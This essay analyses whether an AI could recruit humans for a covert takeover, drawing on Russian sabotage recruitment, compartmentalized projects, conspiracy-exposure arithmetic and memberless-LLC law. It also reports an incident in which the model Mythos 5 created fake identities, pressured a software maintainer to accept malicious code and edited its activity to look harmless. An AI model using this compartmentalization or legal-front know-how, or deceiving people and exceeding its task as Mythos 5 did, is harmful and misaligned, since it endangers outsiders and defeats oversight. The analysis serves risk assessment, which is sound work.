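Krook argues that a hired person gives an AI agent a body and senses, and also discusses who is to blame if the work causes harm. A user gives an agent a goal, the agent breaks it into tasks, and workers carry them out. Each of them sees or controls only part of what happens. Krook compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan.

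He considers three cases. An agent might commit a crime that its user didn't ask for while pursuing a lawful goal. The agent's user might be anonymous, so nobody can establish what they intended. Or a user might instruct a team of agents to commit a crime, and each agent might then recruit several workers. The law has trouble with all three because it usually requires a guilty mind. The worker may not know about the crime, the developer couldn't predict it, and the agent isn't a legal person. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody is properly responsible.

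This gap in criminal law matters for takeover mostly because it weakens deterrence. If they expect no punishment, workers have less reason to ask questions and users have less reason to supervise an agent with a credit card. Krook proposes making both liable for commonly known risks, even if they meant no harm. Workers who took that law seriously would probably want to know more before accepting odd jobs, which would make it harder for an AI to recruit them while hiding its purpose. Even without such a law, people can still notice a plot, and police can intercept a delivery before a court decides whom to convict.

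Krook's claim about physical abilities is true but easy to overstate. An agent can get a physical task done if it can describe the task, pay for it and check the result, and if someone is willing to do it. An agent that hires a driver can get a box across town, but not into a secure building unless the driver has a pass, and it learns what the driver saw only if the driver reports it honestly.

His one detailed real case also involves no hiring. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had told him his plan was wise. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which did not recruit him or organize anything. The case is evidence that an AI can embolden someone who already wants to do harm,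 but it is little help in judging whether an agent could find and direct such a person.

### Errands and harder work

Getting people to do short, lawful errands looks easy. Many people apply and accept vague explanations, and at least some do the job. An AI agent that can use a website and has a funded account could plausibly arrange a delivery or a photograph today, although there are few public cases where it is clear that no person was directing the agent.

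It is much less certain that AI agents can hire people for skilled work. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on "tasks anyone can do", though he said that people also post skilled ones such as photography and security audits. In the February sample, an account connected as an AI agent offered $90 for a 3D model of a robot shell. The listing got 31 applications, but there is no sign that anyone delivered the design. Applicants also describe their own skills, so an agent hiring a technician for a server site would have to work out which applicants were competent.

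There are few public examples of AI agents hiring people for long jobs. YeckehZaare found that 19% of listings asked for work, availability or proof on more than one occasion, so some posters want a continuing arrangement. The most relevant case could be an AI-managed laundromat, which Y Combinator's profile lists among RentAHuman's live experiments. A laundromat needs someone to turn up every day and deal with broken machines, as Karnofsky's headquarters would. RentAHuman says it is learning how agents recover from failures there, but it has published no results.

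The February listings contain a worrying hint that some people would take dangerous or illegal work. One listing for creating accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one connected to impersonating someone at work drew 72. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site was moderating its content. These numbers probably exaggerate how many applicants would have gone through with the work, since applying takes little effort and some may not have realized anything was wrong. They also leave out anyone who read a listing and reported it. The application counts therefore give a rough upper limit on how often such offers would succeed for a few minor frauds, but they don't measure how often the offers would expose a plot.

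### A more decisive test

The most useful missing figure is how often agents complete multi-step jobs with no human help beyond the people they hire. Researchers could give an agent a budget, a funded account and a lawful goal that needs several people, such as renting a market stall, stocking it and running it for a weekend. They would then leave the agent alone, unlike in the GPT-4 test, and publish every attempt, including the failures. For comparison, a person could organize the same job through the same hiring site.

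Completion rates for single errands don't measure how often an agent can finish a job made of several. If each errand succeeds 80% of the time, a job that requires five succeeds only about a third of the time. But an agent that notices each failure and can hire one replacement for that errand, who also succeeds 80% of the time, would finish about 82% of such jobs. Noticing that a worker has sent a misleading photograph, and finding someone else before the deadline, may therefore matter more than persuading the first person to accept the errand.

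If agents did nearly as well as human organizers, physical errands would no longer be a serious obstacle for an AI with money, and the remaining questions would be about skills, access and secrecy. If agents mostly failed even with willing workers and nothing to hide, they would presumably do worse on a covert project. The test would still provide little evidence about people's willingness to do serious harm. The closest evidence on that comes from states that recruit saboteurs online.

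## What online recruitment for sabotage shows

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people across Europe have set fires, vandalized buildings and photographed infrastructure for clients they often knew only through a messaging app. European governments attribute many of these jobs to Russian intelligence services, but Moscow denies involvement. Researchers call the recruits disposable agents, meaning people a recruiter finds online for one or a few illegal tasks and expects to lose. They are the closest human precedent for an AI that hires strangers to do harm, since they may know the recruiter only as an account that sends messages and money.

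Russia came to rely on online recruits partly because it had lost many of its own intelligence officers in Europe. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the risk firm Dragonfly. European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover after the invasion of Ukraine. Russian officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents before 2022, but fewer than 10% since 2024. Russia faced a mild version of a problem an AI would have, which is getting physical tasks done in places where it has no personnel of its own.

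### How researchers count the incidents

The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports the newest count, from a November paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). In the 12 months to September 2026, IISS counted 14 arson attacks, up from seven the year before, and 11 incidents with explosives, up from four. The rise is steep, but 25 such incidents in a year is not many for a whole continent.

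Dragonfly's total is much larger, at more than 800 incidents between the invasion and August 2026, but it includes anything potentially linked to Russia. Over a third of this year's incidents involved stray military drones, which don't require recruiting strangers.

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC, presents a stricter dataset of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. The researchers often wait until an investigation has ended before they attribute an incident to Russia, so their count is much lower than a count of suspected cases. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas the dataset attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years.

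Recent figures also look too low because investigations take time. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted only four cases of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). ICCT has since added eight incidents from early 2025 that it had missed. The two counts use different definitions, but an apparent lull could easily reflect a backlog of unsolved cases.

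### Who took the jobs

About 95% of the people in ICCT's dataset had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and 25 were 21 or younger. The largest group came from former Soviet states, and most of them were in their thirties to fifties and short of money. Roughly 90% of all perpetrators worked with at least one other person.

Almost all of them wanted to be paid, including most of those who sympathized with Russia. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*, summarizing a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), puts payments at hundreds to thousands of euros. ICCT found that people who traveled to another country for a job mostly received a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, arguably because they would attempt more ambitious attacks.

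Nobody has a good figure for how many recruits knew who they were working for. ICCT identified 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, about 15% of its dataset, and all but one of them knew that they were working for Russian intelligence. Some of the others must have known too, but ICCT gives no total and reports that the youngest recruits were often unaware of the real client.

Even the 15% may be slightly too high. ICCT's examples of these believers include the group that burned a London warehouse in 2024, but a judge later found that only its leader knew about the Russian connection when the fire started. She also thought his main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his professed support for Russia might have been role-playing.

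### The London warehouse fire

The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) gives the judge's account of the case. Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer in Leicester, contacted the Wagner Group in June 2023. Wagner was a mercenary organization that came under the direct control of the Russian leadership that summer. Earl received offers of money for "missions" from two anonymous accounts. He passed the first mission, which involved a warehouse, to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves did not know what the warehouse was for when he recruited his friend Nii Mensah, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena.

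On the night of March 20, 2024, an acquaintance drove the three men to the warehouse, which held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it to Earl. A lorry driver tried to put it out, and people living nearby had to leave their flats. Sixty firefighters attended. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about £1.3 million.

The client thought the work was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. According to LBC, the court heard that the men who went to the warehouse were "amateurs" who never got the money they had hoped for.

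Earl and Reeves carried on anyway, discussing attacks on two London businesses owned by a Russian dissident and a plan to kidnap him. By now Reeves knew who the client was, and he approached Mensah again. Police arrested Earl on April 10, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah just over a week later. The judge found that without the arrests the second attack would very likely have gone ahead.

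| Person | Part in the fire | Knew of the Russian link that night? | Money | Total sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Dealt with the client | Yes | €5,000, by his own account | 23 years, including 6 on licence |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | No | Expected £8,000 and was told he would get nothing | 13 years |
| Mensah | Recruited the others and filmed | No | Offered £20,000, with no evidence that he got it | 10 years |
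| Rose | Lit the fire | No | Unpaid | 9 years 10 months |
| Asmena | Found the driver | No | Unpaid | 8 years |
| Ashton Evans | None, but he knew the plan | Probably | Hoped to profit from the second plot | 10 years |

Some of these sentences also cover drug dealing, carrying a knife or the second plot. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. The judge pointed out that no Russian was at risk of capture, and she did not identify the people behind the two accounts in her remarks.

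The case counts somewhat against Lee's argument that helpers would alert the authorities. Evans knew about the fire in advance and discussed the second attack in detail, and Reeves boasted to a friend about working for Wagner. The judge mentions nobody who went to the police, though a drug dealer's contacts are less likely than most people to do so, and an AI that recruited skilled technicians would be dealing with different people.

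### Failures and arrests

In the first version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset, which ran to July 2025, saboteurs carried out 89 of 110 planned acts and the authorities foiled the other 21 (19%), according to the German broadcaster DW. The researchers think the real number of foiled plots is significantly higher because intelligence services don't always disclose them. Some of the attacks that went ahead achieved very little.

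Arrest figures vary a lot between countries. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states, 69 for 210 in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and none in Finland or Bulgaria, which had 24 incidents each. These figures don't measure a recruit's odds of getting caught, because one plot can produce many arrests, as the London fire did. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a single plot to send incendiary parcels. Drone, ship and cyber incidents have led to no arrests. ICCT's dataset of 172 people doesn't give the odds either, because it leaves out recruits whom nobody has identified.

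In a second London case, in May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych set fire to a car and two houses connected to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, for a client he knew only as "EL". According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), he had never met EL and didn't ask whose car it was. The man who came along to help him hadn't known about the plan and ran off once he understood it. EL paid nothing for the car because the job was unsatisfactory, but Lavrynovych still agreed to burn the houses.

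The man who ran off seems not to have warned anyone, since Lavrynovych set both house fires within the next five days. A recruiter has much more to fear from someone who exposes the plot than from someone who only refuses to help. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* reports that Lavrynovych and the friend who had found him a helper were still arrested within a week of counter-terrorism detectives taking over the case. The judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years and the friend to two. She made no finding about whom EL worked for, so the case is evidence about anonymous recruitment and not about Russia.

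### Why a recruiter can accept these losses

Disposable agents are cheap compared with the damage they can do. If Earl told the truth about his €5,000, the warehouse fire did damage worth roughly 300 times what the client paid. Even if the client had paid ten such groups and only one had succeeded, the ratio would be about 30 to one. These ratios leave out the handlers' wages, but each handler could spread their time over many recruits. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a dance instructor in Russia who recruited at least a dozen agents for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024.

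Recruits also know little that could expose their recruiters. If Earl had told the police everything he knew about his client, they would have had only two account names. European police can't easily arrest a recruiter who stays in Russia, even after they find out who he is.

When an arrest ends one group's work, Russia's campaign continues with other people, whereas the earlier arithmetic for covert takeovers assumed that one exposure would end the plot. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the RUSI report, argues in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and drain security resources. An AI would have the same advantage only if a recruit's arrest didn't lead investigators back to the AI or its servers.

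### What an AI could do without a state

The client in the London fire only had to send messages, judge a video and pay in cryptocurrency. An AI agent could plausibly do all of this, and the listings on RentAHuman suggest that software can already do the same for lawful tasks. An agent might also work on a larger scale, since copies of a model could hold thousands of conversations at once. But the client had to persuade only Earl. He and his friends found everyone else, relying on trust between people who mostly knew each other offline.

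Money is probably not the main obstacle either, because an AI that can earn or steal money online could easily pay a few thousand euros per job.

A state's protection is harder for an AI to replace. ICCT describes several people convicted or wanted by Russia for crimes who suddenly disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. An AI can't drop criminal charges, and it has no country to keep its handlers safe. It might hide copies of itself on many servers, but any company that noticed them could delete them without a foreign government's permission.

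Russia can also be patient. Its campaign has lasted more than four years, through hundreds of arrests and expulsions, and its intelligence services will still exist next year whatever happens to this year's recruits. An AI that might soon be replaced by a newer model can't count on having years to learn from its failures.

IISS divides the people involved into three groups by skill. Unskilled recruits are by far the largest group, semi-skilled recruits may use explosives, and Russian intelligence officers handle the high-priority targets. If strangers hired online could do the hardest jobs, Russia would have less reason to risk its own officers. However, more of the semi-skilled recruits are using complex methods, so the gap between them and the officers may be narrowing.

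Using people closer to the state doesn't guarantee success. In August 2026 German police found a drone with a detonator near a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport. *The GRU's dud drone* (Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026) attributes the failed operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators have identified two suspects.

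### Damage is not control

None of these operations gave Russia control of anything. That alone is weak evidence about takeover, because Russia wasn't trying to seize a government. But IISS finds that the campaign also failed at its more modest goal of reducing support for Ukraine. European governments kept sending military aid. Their defense spending rose by around 12% in 2024 and again in 2025, and the sabotage seems to have contributed to the increase.

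Governments have also learned from the attacks. British prosecutors used a new National Security Act against Earl, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). In November 2026 the domestic intelligence agency MI5 and the defense ministry warned companies that supply Ukraine about the threat. But these responses have not stopped the campaign. Countermeasures were probably part of the reason for the apparent decline in early 2025, according to Small Wars Journal, though this is difficult to prove, and sabotage has increased since then. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, describes the wider campaign as becoming more frequent, physical and overt.

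A defender of the substitution claim could reply that an AI might need its recruits only to cause disruption, perhaps to delay a decision or keep investigators busy for a week while copies of the AI do the important work elsewhere. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, told Cole that the sheer number of incidents takes up security agencies' time. Amateurs who are unreliable and soon arrested could be good enough to cause that kind of disruption.

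This reply is reasonable, but it applies to only a small part of a takeover. An AI preparing in secret usually wants less attention, and a fire brings detectives who look for whoever ordered it. Russia could tolerate that because governments already suspected Russia. Most other jobs in a takeover involve building or maintaining things rather than destroying them. Karnofsky's AI headquarters, for example, needs reliable technicians who attract no notice, and someone who will burn a car for a stranger and film it badly is poorly suited to that work.

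### What would count as an AI recruiter

Neither London judgment identifies an AI as the recruiter, and ICCT's dataset lists no such case. A case in which a criminal used a chatbot to write messages to recruits would add little evidence that AI can recruit saboteurs on its own, since the criminal would still supply the goal, the money and the judgment about whom to trust. The evidence would be stronger if investigators recovered records showing that an AI agent had decided to hire someone for a crime, paid them and checked the work without any person telling it to.

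An AI that kept operating after the arrests would be more worrying still. If it replaced several lost recruits and kept its money and servers for months, that would be good evidence that it didn't need a state's protection. It would be less worrying if recruits quit or called the police much more often once they suspected that their client was an AI, although Lavrynovych's lack of curiosity about EL suggests that many would never ask.

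## Whether people can help without knowing it

The men who set fires in London for anonymous clients knew they were committing arson, even if they misjudged who was paying them. An AI would be safer with helpers who saw nothing wrong with their work. The usual way to get such helpers is compartmentalization, which means dividing a project so that each worker sees only one part and cannot infer the purpose of the whole.

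### Dividing the work and joining it again

Suppose an AI wants a hidden server site like Karnofsky's headquarters. An electrician could wire the building under a work order for cold storage. A purchasing agent could buy chips for a firm that supposedly forecasts the weather, and a freight company could deliver them in sealed crates. Each job has an innocent explanation, and these people have no reason to meet.

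Whoever coordinates these helpers has to cut the project into parts that make sense separately, and write instructions so complete that nobody needs to ask what a part is for. Later the coordinator has to join the parts and work out why they don't fit. An electrician who believes the building is for freezers will wire it for freezers, and being careful won't reveal that the servers need far more power. On an ordinary project, a colleague who knew the plan might notice the mistake, but here only the coordinator can.

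The coordinator of a human plot is the person who could reveal the most about it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) discusses another philosopher's claim that guilt or self-interest would eventually lead some member of a government plot to tell a lover or a relative. An AI coordinator has no lover or relative to tell, and its copies could manage thousands of parts of a plan without letting any person see the whole. This is probably the biggest difference between an AI's secret project and any past one. However, the copies run on someone's computers, and a company's monitoring software or another AI might read what they write.

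Using unwitting helpers also requires a very capable AI. These helpers are easy to recruit and work for low wages, and the AI needs less loyalty from them if it divides the work so that none of them can see its purpose. But it then needs more skill at designing the tasks and checking the results from a distance.

### The Manhattan Project

The American program that built the first atomic bombs employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium. Most learned what the machines were for when they heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945.

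So a very large workforce can do exacting work for years without knowing what it is making. But these workers knew that their own government employed them and that the country was at war, which gave them a good reason not to ask. The army also controlled the site, and its security officers discouraged talk. A shell company run by an AI could offer wages and a cover story, but little else to keep workers from asking questions or talking.

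The physicist Richard Feynman described the dangers of this secrecy in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at Oak Ridge were handling uranium solutions without knowing that the solutions could start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that far smaller amounts are dangerous in water. Feynman had to insist that the plant would be unsafe unless its staff learned how the material behaved.

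Richard Feynman supervised a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing why. They took nine months to do three problems. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods, worked nights without supervision, and did nine problems in three months. Feynman told this story 30 years later, and some of the gain came from running several problems at once, so the ninefold speedup doesn't reliably show how much ignorance had slowed them. It still suggests that people can do skilled work much more slowly when they don't know its purpose.

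The secret also leaked, but mainly through people who understood it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. In 1942, another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, had already warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He inferred this from the lack of new American papers on nuclear fission, not from anything Oak Ridge workers had said.

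### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died soon afterward. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show. According to their defense, men using false names had previously paid them to play harmless tricks on strangers.

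If the women told the truth, this is a much more disturbing precedent than Oak Ridge, because each would have carried out the decisive step of a murder while believing it was a joke. The rehearsals would have made the final request seem normal. But no court settled whether they knew. Malaysian police said they did, and in 2018 a judge found enough evidence for the trial to continue. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019 without giving a reason, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge a few weeks later.

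The plot also needed much less secrecy than a takeover would, because the deception only had to last until the women touched Kim's face. Airport cameras recorded them, and police arrested both within three days, but by then four North Korean suspects had left the country. An AI could use a deceived helper like this for a single decisive act if the investigation came too late to matter. It couldn't staff a server site this way, because an electrician there would have to keep believing the story through every repair.

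Recruiters also met the women in person. An AI might pose as a television producer over video calls, but nobody knows how much harder it would be to win the same trust without meeting them in person.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose a project has *n* helpers, and each independently exposes it with probability *p*. The chance that it stays hidden is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An earlier example used a 1% risk per helper. Adding a much lower risk, such as a helper who knows almost nothing might pose, gives:

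| Helpers | Stays hidden if *p* = 1% | Stays hidden if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically never | 37% |

If each helper is a hundredth as likely to expose the project, the AI can use about 100 times as many helpers for the same overall risk. A few people who know the plan can therefore add as much risk as a crowd who don't. With ten witting helpers who each have a 1% chance of exposing the project, and 10,000 unwitting ones who each have a 0.001% chance, the project stays hidden 82% of the time. If copies of the AI replaced the ten witting helpers, that would rise to 90%.

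The assumption of independence is doubtful because workers who talk to each other can combine what each of them knows, and 100 workers form 4,950 possible pairs. An AI would therefore want helpers who never meet, which is easier to arrange with freelancers than with people who work in the same building.

The formula is also only as good as the value of *p*. The best-known attempt to estimate one is by the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for so long. In his model, *N* people keep a secret, each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and one leak is enough. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

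*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

He estimated *p* from three real scandals, assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The last column below applies his formula to a group of 1,000.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year | Time for 1,000 people to reach even odds of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million | 170 years |
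| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million | 165 years |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 3 years |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but his numbers support this only if the FBI rate is typical. At the other two rates, 1,000 people could expect to keep their secret for longer than a human lifetime.

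The formula also wrongly treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as a rate, so its result depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the model with weeks instead of years, and a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms workers reached even odds of exposure after five weeks. With the same leak rate, the yearly formula gives about 36 weeks. The difference is negligible for the small groups that an AI would probably hire.

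Hagen's objections are more serious. Grimes sampled only conspiracies that came to light, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. He also counted whole institutions as conspirators, which makes each person look more discreet. In the first case, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. He acknowledged that far fewer probably knew about the program, but chose the high figure to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Hagen also quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the whistleblowers in all three cases were people nearby who discovered what was going on, not conspirators.

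Because Grimes's headcount is inflated, his rate of four in a million a year describes a large staff who mostly don't know the secret. That makes it closer to the risk from an AI's unwitting helpers, such as electricians and couriers, than to the risk from its accomplices. If the rate did apply to unwitting helpers, 10,000 of them would have a 96% chance of getting through a year without exposing anything. But the NSA vets its staff, who can go to prison for leaking, while a freelancer who finds a job odd can post about it the same evening. The true rate for strangers could easily be hundreds of times higher.

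Exposure also stops a conspiracy only if it reaches someone who acts on it. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic work, and they ignored him for years. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Both make exposure less of a threat to an AI, particularly one whose plan takes little time.

### What ignorance costs in errors

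A low risk of exposure doesn't help much if the parts don't work. In a hypothetical project with 20 parts, each made by a different helper, one uncorrected error ruins the whole. If the AI explains the purpose, each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the project and a 1% chance of making such an error. The project stays hidden and works 67% of the time. If the AI explains nothing, the exposure risk might fall to 0.01% per helper while the error rate rises to 10%. The project then succeeds only 12% of the time, and errors cause almost all the failures.

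If the coordinator catches nine in ten of those errors and has them fixed, the success rate rises to 82%, higher than with informed helpers. These numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy helps only a coordinator who is good at checking. This is another reason secrecy suits wiring better than laboratory work, where a chemist who knew the purpose might have seen why a procedure was failing.

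Corrections also reveal information to helpers. A job on a freezer warehouse seems stranger if the warehouse suddenly needs ten times the power. The AI can invent a reason, but each new reason has to agree with everything the helper has already seen. Some helpers can't remain so ignorant anyway. The nominal owner of a company, for example, may have to answer a bank's questions about what the company does.

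### The maintainer who refused

In the fake-account incident that Greenblatt recounted, an AI actually tried to turn a stranger into an unwitting helper. This happened in July 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a practice network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. The model turned to the public software project, which was unrelated to the exercise, only after its permitted attempts failed. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had to approve the model's code.

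According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it telling a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

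The refusal is encouraging, but a maintainer's job is to inspect what Mythos 5 needed to hide, while a courier with a sealed parcel has no chance to look inside. The case is therefore better evidence about reviewers, bank officers and inspectors than about people who run errands. AISI thought that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance".

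AISI learned of the problem from its own security team, not from the maintainer's suspicion. The team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network and stopped the runs within an hour. The exposure formula counts only helpers, so it leaves out the risk that the AI's own activity exposes the project. If that risk has probability *m*, the chance of staying hidden falls to (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)^*n*, which can't exceed 1 − *m* even if the helpers know nothing about the project.

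In October, AISI published a fuller account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character and therefore a fair target. It continued the attack in every sample even when the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. When its notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

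Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments always favored carrying on with the task. The behavior is worrying, but it would also handicap a coordinator, who has to judge accurately what each helper knows. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

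The behavior appeared in several runs and in more than one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32% of the time, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never. The newer Claude models were more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested, so these figures may overstate how much safer they are. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account.

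### Tests of what people and AIs can infer

The same simulations provide some evidence on whether an AI can infer a purpose that nobody has told it. They looked like ordinary hacking exercises, but their real purpose was to test whether the models would misbehave. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified the purpose, at least in part, 45% of the time. If asking helps as much with other hidden purposes, a technician who asks a chatbot what strange instructions are for is much better protected than one who only uses it to help carry them out.

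In a more direct experiment, an AI would divide a lawful project with a harmless secret purpose among hired workers. Researchers would record how many workers guess the purpose, how many of those tell anyone, and whether pairs guess it more often than individuals. A second group who know the purpose would do the same jobs, so that researchers could measure how many more errors workers make when they don't know it, and how many of those the AI catches. Another AI could then try to infer the purpose from one fragment of the project, then five, then 20.

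Such a study could show fairly easily that compartmentalization fails, but showing that it works on a large scale would be much harder. If none of 300 workers exposed the project, the risk of exposure could still be as high as 1% per worker, which is enough to expose a project with 10,000 helpers. Ruling out a risk above 0.01% would take about 30,000 workers with no exposures.

The tests with AIs would be cheaper to repeat and perhaps more useful, since a freelance site or payment company could use the same kind of AI to check every job it handles. The coordinator AI in these tests should be allowed to spread its jobs across many accounts and sites, as a real coordinator would.

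## People as legal fronts for AI systems

A courier might never learn what a project is for, but it is harder to hide this from the person whose name is on the lease. Landlords, banks and tax offices ask that person what the business does and who runs it, so an AI would need a legal front who could answer convincingly.

### What the law asks for

A contract binds legal persons, which are humans and organizations, such as companies, that can own property and sue. Krook notes that the law currently treats an AI as software or property. An AI can still negotiate a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, a program can form a valid contract that no human has looked at, but the contract binds whoever was using the program. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements,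 and made the airline pay. If an AI negotiated a lease, the tenant would likewise be a person or organization rather than the AI.

Banks have stricter requirements. A US bank must collect and verify a new customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is human. When a company opens its first account, the bank generally has to identify any human who owns a quarter or more of it. Even if there is no such owner, the company generally has to name one human with significant responsibility for running it.

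Registering a company in the United States involves much weaker checks. Most states don't ask who will own it, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners. Britain has required new company directors to prove their identity since November 2025, and gave existing directors about a year to do the same. A European Union regulation with common rules for identifying the humans behind a company will apply from July 2027.

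### Companies with no human members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could get most of the powers of a legal person without any change in US law. He first made the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American business form whose owners are called members. Its internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's argument has four steps:

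1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.
4. The company still exists, so it can own property, make contracts and sue, and the program controls what it does.

In this argument, the company is already a legal person, so the software doesn't have to become one. The third step is the controversial one. Under the model statute that Bayern discussed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. He read this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement can't change. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each would have a member.

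Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, agreed with Bayern about the law and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that programs could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that such companies would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by humans. A company name would also hide that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because American states mostly don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another that wants its business.

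In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Matthew Scherer argues against Bayern that existing LLC law doesn't allow software to gain legal personhood this way. A judge could easily agree, since it would be odd for an agreement among members to govern a company that has no members. Other kinds of company exclude the arrangement more clearly. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and every British company needs at least one human director. A human director could obey the software, but the AI would then depend on a human front again.

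Even if Bayern is right, a memberless company would have practical trouble. A bank would still ask for a human in charge, and the US Internal Revenue Service requires the name of a responsible individual before it issues a company's tax number. The company might therefore own a server site but be unable to open a bank account to pay for its electricity. Setting up the company also requires a human's cooperation, though only briefly.

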